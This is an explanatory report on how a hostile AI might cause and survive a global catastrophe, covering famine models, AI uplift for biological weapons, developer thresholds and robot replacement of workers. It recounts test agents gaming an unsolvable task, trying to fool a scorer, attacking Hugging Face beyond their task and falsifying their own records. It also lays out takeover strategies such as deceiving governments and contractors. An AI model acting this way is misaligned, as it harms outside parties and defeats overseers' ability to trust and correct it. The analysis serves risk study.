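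These figures are probably too low, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. The model leaves out seed, and most maize farmers buy hybrid seed every year from companies that would have stopped producing it. Its estimates for farming without machines also come from places that already farm that way, where people have animals, tools and experience that a farmer in Iowa lacks. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a fall of about 60%.

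Even so, the food balance looks surprisingly good. If every cereal harvest fell by 48%, the harvest would fall short of survival rations for everyone by only about 95 million tonnes a year, and current stocks could cover that gap for ten years. If harvests fell by 60%, the stocks would last about two years.

Distribution is the greater problem. A city of 10 million people on survival rations needs about 5,500 tonnes of grain a day, or 220 full lorries, and people would have to mill and cook it without electricity. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues. They calculate that the world's diesel stocks could run farm machinery for about a year, which would leave petrol for essential transport. But most heavy lorries also burn diesel, so governments would have to choose between using it to bring in the next harvest and using it to deliver food already harvested.

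A much milder shortage of farm supplies is already under way. El Balad reports that disruption to energy, raw materials and transport cut world fertiliser trade to 113 million tonnes between January and August 2026, from 132 million in the same months of 2025. The 2026 harvest is still the second largest on record, so farming can absorb a loss of this size for a while, although some of the effect may not appear until the next harvest.

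### Trade after a catastrophe

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of nuclear war and a worldwide loss of industry. They modelled the main trade flows in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans as a network, and reduced each country's exports in line with its lost yields. In the model, most countries lost 25 to 50% of their food imports after a loss of industry and 50 to 100% after a nuclear war with 37 million tonnes of soot, although the overall damage to yields was similar.

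The difference arises because cooling is worst in the far north, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow much of the grain that other countries buy. In the soot scenario, Australia is the only major wheat exporter left, and if it stopped selling, the wheat trade would practically end. Loss of industry spreads the damage more evenly. If cooling and loss of industry happened together, many countries would lose 70 to 100% of their imports. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a literature review, notes that countries hit in a nuclear war would probably lose much of their industry as well.

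When Jehn and colleagues removed countries from the trade network at random, trade became less stable only gradually. But when they removed the biggest exporters first, the network collapsed after losing 10 to 20% of these countries.

Their model may overestimate trade, while Xia's probably underestimates it. Their model assumes that a country with 30% less grain cuts its exports by 30%, but a frightened government might ban exports altogether. In 2007 and 2008, the price of rice roughly tripled within months after India, Vietnam and others restricted exports, even though the world had just had a good harvest.

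### Resilient foods

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, argues that most of these deaths would be preventable. Several of its researchers worked on the yield and trade studies above. They look for "resilient foods", which people could produce in large amounts without normal sunlight or industry. *ALLFED's 2024 Highlights* describes a review of such foods, which recommends that countries prepare national plans and keep trade going.

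Redirecting animal feed to people is the simplest measure, because the crops already exist. In Xia's scenario of a war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, the world's food supply falls by 42% if farmers keep their animals as usual, and by 28% if half of the feed goes to people. After the largest war, the same change reduces the loss only from 81% to 77%, because hardly any feed grows.

Moving crops could achieve more. In the 37-million-tonne scenario, Russia loses about 90% of its food supply and India about 9%. Farmers in warm countries could therefore replace tropical crops with wheat, potatoes and other crops that tolerate cold. They would need seed for these crops before the planting season.

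Seaweed grows quickly and needs no farmland. Florian Jehn and colleagues ran simulations in a 2024 paper and found that tropical seas would remain suitable for growing it even after a large nuclear war. Production could reach the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months, depending mainly on how fast people could build seaweed farms. Much of this would have to become animal feed or fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it.

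Greenhouses can keep crops warm, but the world has only about 1.3 million hectares of them. Feeding a tenth of humanity at survival level would take about 165 million tonnes of grain a year. At three tonnes per hectare, that would require 55 million hectares of greenhouses, more than forty times the present area. Simple plastic sheeting would be enough to cover the crops, but people would have to make and transport it.

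After the worst war, none of these sources would be enough alone, and even together they might come too late. If harvests fell by 90%, stored grain would last about nine months even on survival rations, while seaweed would take 9 to 14 months to reach full production. A delay of a few months could therefore kill hundreds of millions of people. Most resilient foods also need ropes, plastic, factories or ships, as Moersdorf and colleagues note, so they help least when industry has failed. The options then are mostly older farming methods and simple techniques such as extracting nutrients from leaves.

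### If an adversary interferes

These plans mostly assume that people may panic or act selfishly, but that nobody is trying to make the famine worse. A hostile AI could make it worse without destroying any food, for example by spreading false reports that a neighbour was hoarding or by convincing a government that a shipment was contaminated. The rice crisis of 2008 suggests that a few export bans can prompt others, and only a handful of governments would have much grain to withhold. Seaweed farms and new plastics factories would also be vulnerable, because they depend on many suppliers coordinating quickly.

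Other parts of the response would be much harder to stop. The world has about 600 million farms, most of them small, and a family can eat its maize instead of feeding it to pigs without using a computer or getting permission. Britain rationed food from 1940 to 1954 using paper ration books and shopkeepers. Governments could agree on export quotas in advance and confirm them in person, so that a forged message would have less effect.

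Interference would probably do the most damage in densely populated countries that import much of their food, and the least in farming regions that use few industrial supplies. It would also be most effective in the first year, while people were still deciding whether to trust one another with the remaining stocks.

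## What AI systems can do towards such attacks today

A hostile AI would need scientific knowledge, laboratory work and some way to act in the physical world to attack people with a pathogen or a poison. It would probably also need human help and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped. Starting a nuclear war or worsening a famine would take less science and more deception. Current systems are much better at some of these things than at others, and an attack fails if any essential part is missing.

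Researchers measure both uplift and what an AI system can do by itself, and the two are easily confused. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system, compared with other sources such as a search engine. Uplift studies always include a person who can do the physical work and has a reason to finish it. A system might save a chemist months of reading but be unable to do the lab work itself, so strong uplift is little evidence of what a hostile AI could do unless it can also find a willing chemist.

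### Scientific knowledge and planning

AI systems now match or beat specialists on many written tests of biology. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which candidates work out why an experiment has gone wrong, often with a photograph to help. A question may have several correct options, and a candidate has to pick out all of them to get it right. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, said that virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialities, teams of virologists scored about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%.

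Other AI systems work directly on genetic sequences. Moulange described one that designed new viruses that infect only bacteria. Many of them worked when scientists built them, and some outperformed their natural relatives. The experiment shows that software can propose a working genome for a very simple virus. People still built and tested the designs, which they could do quickly because bacteria are easy to grow. There is no comparable way to test how an infection would spread among people.

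In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported tests with PhD scientists of Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most capable model. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist wrote better plans than any of the pairs that had one. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

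The model probably does save time, but the graders' figure is an estimate, and no pair worked without the model for comparison. Six pairs are also too few to show that specialists have lost their advantage. The task was defensive and ended with a document, so it measured planning but none of the later steps.

The same model had weaknesses that would matter more to an AI working alone. In the chemistry tests, people had to check its arithmetic, its first plans were too optimistic, and it stated invented figures with the same certainty as real ones. It was poor at generating new ideas. Users with more expertise benefited more from it, partly because they could spot its mistakes. An unsupervised AI would have to catch those mistakes itself or discover them through failed experiments.

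### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus, in this case a harmless one.

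Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also got further before they failed, with a larger share of the AI group succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

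A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each stage of a longer project would overstate the effect. The same model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for the three central tasks together, probably because people who finish one task tend to finish the others.

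So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against a very large benefit from the AI systems of 2025 than against a moderate one.

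The participants' experience suggests why the benefit of AI was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show physical technique. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed work on genetic sequences, and novices could not tell that the answers were wrong. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

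The trial's age is its biggest limitation. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only in the trial's last few weeks. Several generations of models have followed, and users have more practice. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A repeat with late-2026 models would probably show a larger effect, but nobody has published one, so the size of that effect is a guess.

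### Who gains the most

Wiblin and Moulange think that studies of novices focus on the wrong people. They expect AI to help most with people of intermediate skill, who can use good advice but could not succeed without it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI triples everyone's odds of success. A novice's chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, a trained scientist's from 30% to 56%, and a leading expert's from 95% to 98%. The scientist gains 26 percentage points, the expert 3 and the novice only 0.2. Novices would have to outnumber scientists by more than a hundred to one to account for as many extra successes.

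Who is in the middle depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that for something as hard as mirror bacteria, only a state programme might be close enough to success for AI to make the difference. A hostile AI would therefore gain less from many untrained followers than from a few scientists, who are harder to recruit and easier for governments to watch.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds that trigger stronger precautions, and these are the closest thing to an official scale of danger. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

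- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be sure. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thinks the model could speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially raise its chance of success. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra filters on biology and chemistry.

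In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, like its other models of that class, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. It again concluded that Mythos 5.1, released in September, did not reach CB-2.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with that conclusion but criticises how Anthropic reached it. Much of the evidence was the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic did not report asking any outside group to check its findings on biology and chemistry, although it had done so for other risks. These are serious weaknesses in a judgement that Anthropic itself considers close.

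Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the policy used to define the threshold by how much a model helped moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now the model must substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one.

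OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a High model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself using connected equipment. The Critical level therefore covers an AI acting without people, whereas both of Anthropic's thresholds assume a human team. OpenAI first treated a system as High in July 2025, as a precaution.

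All of these classifications describe models without their safeguards, and most users never get such a model. Filters on its own answers would not hold back a hostile AI that controlled the computers it ran on. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated and well-funded government could also have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the model.

### A laboratory run by software

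Robots can do some of the work that novices find difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. The project tested more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds.

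The companies aimed to produce a harmless protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. Their paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram fell 40% below the previous best and the yield rose by 27%. Six months of experiments needed "minimal human intervention", according to R&D World.

People had nevertheless built the laboratory, chosen the problem and connected the model to the robots beforehand. They had also added automatic checks that each proposed experiment was properly specified, and staff still had to keep the robots supplied. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautioned against giving AI all the credit for the gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable but the limitations significant.

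The problem suited a machine unusually well because each reaction was small and cheap, could fail without consequences, and produced a number the model could use immediately. Feedback from work on a dangerous organism would be much slower and less reliable.

Still, the project suggests that an AI may be able to do experiments without hands. The scientist Stephen Turner has warned, according to Semafor, that such systems are advancing faster than the rules that govern them. For now, an AI trying to misuse an automated laboratory would depend on the company that owned the laboratory, whose staff can see orders, refuse them and switch off the equipment. The owner's checks on customers therefore matter at least as much as the model's skill.

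### Reaching the physical world

Outside a laboratory, an AI can act through networked equipment or through people who follow its instructions. There is no public evidence that an AI system has obtained dangerous materials, set up a secret workshop or released anything harmful. Robots that could do such work without human labour are not yet in general use.

Breaking into computers is the main exception, because software can do all of it. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Broadly, this level covers models that could attack well-defended systems with little or no human help. OpenAI limited access to the model's full abilities. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

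These ratings are some evidence that an AI could sabotage power, water or chemical plants, but they do not measure that ability directly. An AI could be excellent at finding faults in ordinary software and still fail to get past a plant's mechanical safeguards, or cause a disaster it could not control.

### Persuading people to help

An AI that cannot act physically could try to get people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 preprint by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in written conversations. The AI changed people's attitudes more than either ordinary members of the public or elite competitive debaters did.

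The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. In a separate study of real donations to charity, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers.

This is strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in writing. But a persuader who is twice as good at raising donations may be no better at getting a stranger to commit murder. Giving to charity is legal, easy and widely admired, unlike joining an attack. The study also compared single text conversations, whereas a recruiter for a dangerous plan would have to keep someone's trust for months.

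An AI could make up for a low success rate in recruiting willing helpers by contacting a very large number of people, but that would expose it. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help and one in 100 would report the request, a million requests would produce ten helpers and 10,000 reports. Deception avoids much of this problem, because a contractor who thinks a job is harmless has nothing to report. But it limits the AI to tasks that look harmless, and the person doing them may still ask questions or stop.

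### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI systems acting without permission took place in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

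OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, break into a practice target in a particular way and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared part of OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. One of them gave the others hundreds of assignments.

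Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes without completing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. They began large joint projects to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. As far as they know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

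The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had told them to attack software, though not Hugging Face's. None of this is evidence that they wished to harm people, and the motive the investigators describe doesn't involve injuring anyone or gaining lasting power. The more worrying finding is that agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and joined in anyway. A system that merely ignores people's interests can seriously harm them when they are in the way of its goal.

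One agent judged that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, according to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If agents often differed in this way, a conspiracy of many AI copies would risk refusals and perhaps informers. But this agent does not seem to have alerted anyone, and its refusal did not stop 700 others from taking part.

The case is stronger evidence that agents can coordinate than that they can conceal what they do. Agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained successful falsifications, all small. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That is a long time for a company to miss such an operation on its own computers, but much shorter than the months a secret weapons project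 would probably take. Such a project would also leave evidence, such as purchases, deliveries and witnesses.

The investigation's three researchers had only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they described as often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential information before publication. They wrote that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader on LessWrong still objected that these terms were too restrictive for an independent inquiry.

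At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. One of the investigators at OpenAI, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last such warning.

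### Tacit skill, materials and motive

Sceptics accept that AI speeds up access to knowledge but doubt that knowledge was ever the main obstacle. In the newsletter republished by Portside, Katelyn Jetelina argues that people will have to do physical work with pathogens for the foreseeable future. She says it is an open question how much of the difficulty is getting the knowledge and how much is getting the manual skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

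Those who disagree reply that tacit knowledge has several parts. Moulange points to the troubleshooting test, because only experience was thought to teach someone how to work out why an experiment failed. He concedes that a written test cannot measure how well someone handles a pipette. The trial of novices did measure this, and its results favour the sceptics, at least for beginners using older models. Obtaining materials remains the least studied obstacle, because the trial supplied them.

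A lack of motive may also limit biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are still the deadliest in modern American history. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies such risks, told the magazine that "most people don't want to do terrorism". If motive is missing, extra skill adds little danger. The usual reply is that AI could give skill to the few people who have the motive.

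A hostile AI would already have the motive, so the rarity of past attacks is much less reassuring about it than about human terrorists. But the practical objections apply more strongly to an AI, because it can't physically handle materials or buy supplies in person, as even an unskilled student can.

There is little evidence from actual use. In September, Anthropic reported that over nine months it had stopped five possible attempts to use its models for work that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) says the company saw these as evidence of significant research linked to states of concern, whose scientists routinely get around its controls, rather than as a sign of an imminent threat. Intent was hard to judge because the same research can have peaceful uses.

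The same article cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. Moulange put the chance of a viral pandemic enabled by AI during 2026 at 1 to 2%. These are informed opinions, with no record of past cases to check them against.

The table sets out the public evidence for each ability. It covers help to people as well as what AI systems have done themselves.

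| Ability | Shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning | Saving experts a great deal of time | Replacing specialists in a few areas | Planning a new weapon reliably without expert correction |
| Laboratory work | Directing harmless experiments in a robotic laboratory that people built and supplied | Helping novices with practical tasks | Making a dangerous agent without people |
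| Action in the physical world | Breaking into real companies' computers | Nothing so far | Obtaining materials secretly, or releasing an agent |
| Persuading people | Changing opinions and raising donations in written conversations | Nothing so far | Recruiting people for a deadly attack |
| Acting unseen | Coordinating hundreds of agents without permission | Falsifying records on a small scale and escaping notice for days | Hiding a physical project for months |

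## What a hostile AI would need in order to survive its own attack

An AI that released a lethal pathogen would leave the world's computers undamaged, but the people who keep them running might die or stay at home. Whether an AI could survive its own attack depends largely on how long the computers would run without those workers and whether it could replace the workers before the computers failed.

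### What keeps a data centre running

A data centre needs uninterrupted electricity. Its batteries usually last a few minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, which usually have fuel for one to three days. Once the fuel runs out, the data centre depends on the grid, where power stations have to match demand from second to second. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room while power lines sagged into trees. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, even though the power companies had their normal staff.

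Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so if the cooling fails in a hall full of AI chips, the machines can overheat and shut down automatically within minutes. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* points out that damage to cooling or power equipment can disable a site even if its servers are intact, and that replacement parts can be expensive and hard to find. The largest grid transformers often arrive two to four years after they are ordered.

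An AI spread over several continents also needs undersea cables. These have roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, which repair ships fix. Fishing boats and anchors cause most of the damage, so cables would fail less often if people were gone, but the failures would be permanent without crews to repair them.

Chips wear out more slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and that faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of the stoppages. Software restarted the work with little human help in almost every case. If each chip or memory fault had destroyed a chip, about 1.5% of the chips would have failed in 54 days, or 10% in a year. At that rate, with no replacements, half would still work after six or seven years. Many such faults are temporary, so the true loss is probably smaller.

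Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping them running. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's chip factory in Texas in February 2021, its staff needed more than a month to restore normal production. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) lists what machines would have to do for themselves, from mining very pure quartz to building new power stations.

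### How long it would last without workers

Nobody has tested how long these systems would run unattended. The table gives rough estimates, based on how the equipment works, that assume every worker suddenly disappears.

| Part of the system | Time until it stops | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and coal power stations | Hours to about two weeks | Fuel stops arriving, or a small fault shuts the station down |
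| Nuclear power stations | Hours to weeks | Reactors shut down automatically when the grid becomes unstable |
| Hydroelectric, wind and solar plants | Hours to years | Most disconnect when the grid fails, but some could supply a site directly |
| Data centre on its own generators | 1 to 3 days | Diesel runs out |
| Chips with reliable power and cooling | Years | Parts wear out |
| Production of advanced chips | Hours to days | Machines need constant adjustment and fresh supplies |

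The grid would probably fail within two weeks in most places, and most data centres would stop a few days later. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might keep running for months.

Electricity supplies are much more likely to hold up if workers stay at home than if they die. The power stayed on almost everywhere in the spring of 2020, partly because companies isolated their essential staff. New York's grid operator housed a few dozen control-room workers at its sites. Power companies can also postpone maintenance for months, though the risk of a breakdown grows.

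Specialists who died would be harder to replace. A power station might have 20 specialised jobs, with five people trained for each. If a disease killed half the staff at random, the chance that all five people in a given job died would be 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one job had nobody left would be about 47%. Survivors might learn the job from manuals, but other stations would be short of the same kinds of specialists and could not lend any.

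### The dependence argument

If everyone who maintained its machines died, an AI would stop within days or, at most, a few years. An AI with longer-lasting goals therefore has a reason to wait until it can do without people, or to choose an attack that spares those it needs. Its dependence on people gives much less protection against an attack that kills most of them but not all. In her conversation with Asterisk, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who disagrees with her about most of the timing, agreed. If the number were thirty million, that would be less than 0.4% of humanity, so in numbers alone, more than 99% of the population could die and still leave enough people to sustain an AI.

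However, those 30 million would have to include the workers the AI needed and the farmers, doctors and drivers who keep them alive. An epidemic that killed 99% of people at random would kill about 99% of grid engineers and chip workers too, so the AI would have to protect the people it needed selectively, for example with a vaccine. The estimate is also a guess, and nobody has published the detailed map of the AI industry's workforce that Cotra says she would like to see.

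The argument also assumes that the AI judges its own needs correctly. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the last human workers are replaceable. An AI would face the same uncertainty. It could run one factory without staff for a month, but it couldn't test a whole economy without people unless it removed them, and the loss of a supplier might not be obvious until spare parts ran out. A cautious AI would therefore wait longer, while an overconfident one might kill the people it needed and then fail.

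### When robots could replace the workers

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. Lee told Asterisk that he saw less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Both accept that companies make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but that these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

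If factories made 10,000 adequate robots this year and doubled production every year, an assumption that favours Cotra, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Replacing tens of millions of workers would take a total roughly in that range, if one robot can do one person's job.

This calculation could fail if robots wear out quickly. If robots lasted five years, a workforce of 10 million would need 2 million replacements a year. If they lasted a week, as in one of Lee's examples, it would need 520 million a year. Durability therefore matters at least as much as factory output.

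Lee supports his long estimate with the slow spread of delivery robots and driverless taxis, both of which worked years before they became common. These cases are some evidence of how long the engineering takes, but low profits and slow permits also delayed the machines, and neither would restrain an AI that already controlled factories. Chip production is also far more profitable than delivering food, so companies have a strong reason to automate it well before any conflict. Cotra doubts that AI companies and their suppliers would take more than a couple of years to adopt systems that could do the work.

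Undocumented knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. His reason was that thousands of specialists know how to set particular machines and have never written it all down. Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also learn by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for chip factories but weaker for the many minor suppliers whose work is less profitable to automate. She expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs eventually.

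She also thinks AI might skip today's robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. That would make most of this discussion irrelevant, but it would require scientific discoveries whose timing nobody can yet predict.

### People working for an AI

An AI might not have to wait for robots if people worked for it. Asterisk's two guests discussed a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. The workers would need patience and the use of their hands but little training, so they could replace lost specialists. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything.

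Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human helpers a hostile AI would need to survive its own attack. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might eventually be enough, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thought the number would be far higher because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, for example, that person has to be in Chile. The number matters because an AI that needed only a few hundred helpers could perhaps bribe or threaten them, or find people who wanted it to win. It could hardly do that with tens of millions of people without everyone noticing.

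Lee hoped that people would refuse to live like this, but power workers have usually kept working under dictators and foreign occupiers, partly because their own families needed electricity. Survivors of an epidemic would have the same motive. They might keep the grid running without orders from an AI, especially if they did not know that one had caused the disease.

If power workers knew that an AI was involved in the attack, they could cut off the data centres and keep the electricity for hospitals and water pumps. Engineers can disconnect a large site from the grid in minutes, leaving it only its generators. An AI that relied on human workers would have to keep its part in the attack secret or guard the power stations by force.

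### A small base and slow rebuilding

An AI could also stop using most of its computers and rebuild slowly. Suppose it used 1% of the world's AI chips and kept the rest as spares. If a tenth of the chips in use failed each year, it would use up 0.1% of the total annually, and in theory the stock would last for centuries. Chips, disks and fans also deteriorate in storage, but the AI would probably have decades before it needed a chip factory.

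Electricity and repairs would become urgent much sooner. A few dams or solar farms could power a small AI. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, but the electronics that connect them commonly fail within 10 to 15. The AI would need robots that could repair the power supply, the cooling system and one another, and restore mining and manufacturing before spare parts ran out.

This is probably the best reply to the dependence argument, because it might reduce the necessary workforce from tens of millions of people to thousands of very good robots. No such robots exist in 2026, but they could exist years before machines could run a modern economy. An AI might then survive an attack that destroyed most of its own computing power, if it was patient enough to accept the loss.

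The AI would also need to keep survivors from attacking its site. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would probably miss some people, and a few survivors with ordinary tools could wreck an isolated solar farm. Protecting the site would take more robots, drones and spare parts, all from the same limited stock. A larger protected base, such as one country friendly to it, would be easier to defend but would still have to replace imports from the rest of the world.

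### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Militaries attacked data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine during 2026. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes this as a new front in war. These attacks were part of conflicts between states, but they are the best available evidence of how well data centres withstand explosives.

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers' services can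 keep running if one zone fails, but the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September Amazon said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the company's data centres in the two countries were still offline six months after the attack.

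Later attacks hit AI equipment. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three sites belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, which housed three supercomputers with American-designed chips. The Kaluga site was Russia's largest data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian version of a Politico report, quoted a security researcher who said two of the sites were still not working. He expected the equipment to be hard to replace because Russia has to import most of it despite sanctions and strong world demand.

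Software survived these attacks better than buildings did. Most of Amazon's customers had moved to other regions before Bahrain went offline. Scientific American reported that when a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September, only about one in 20 of the owner's customers were affected, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A hostile AI could also keep copies of itself in many countries, but every site it lost would still reduce its computing power.

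Companies are now making data centers harder to attack. Operators can put screens around generators and cooling units. The Emirates are considering dispersed and underground sites for a large AI project, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. These measures make sense against drones, but they would also make it harder for people to stop a hostile AI that had taken over a site.

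### Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) has little direct effect on human bodies, but it can disable electrical equipment far away. In July 1962, an American nuclear test high above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres from the explosion.

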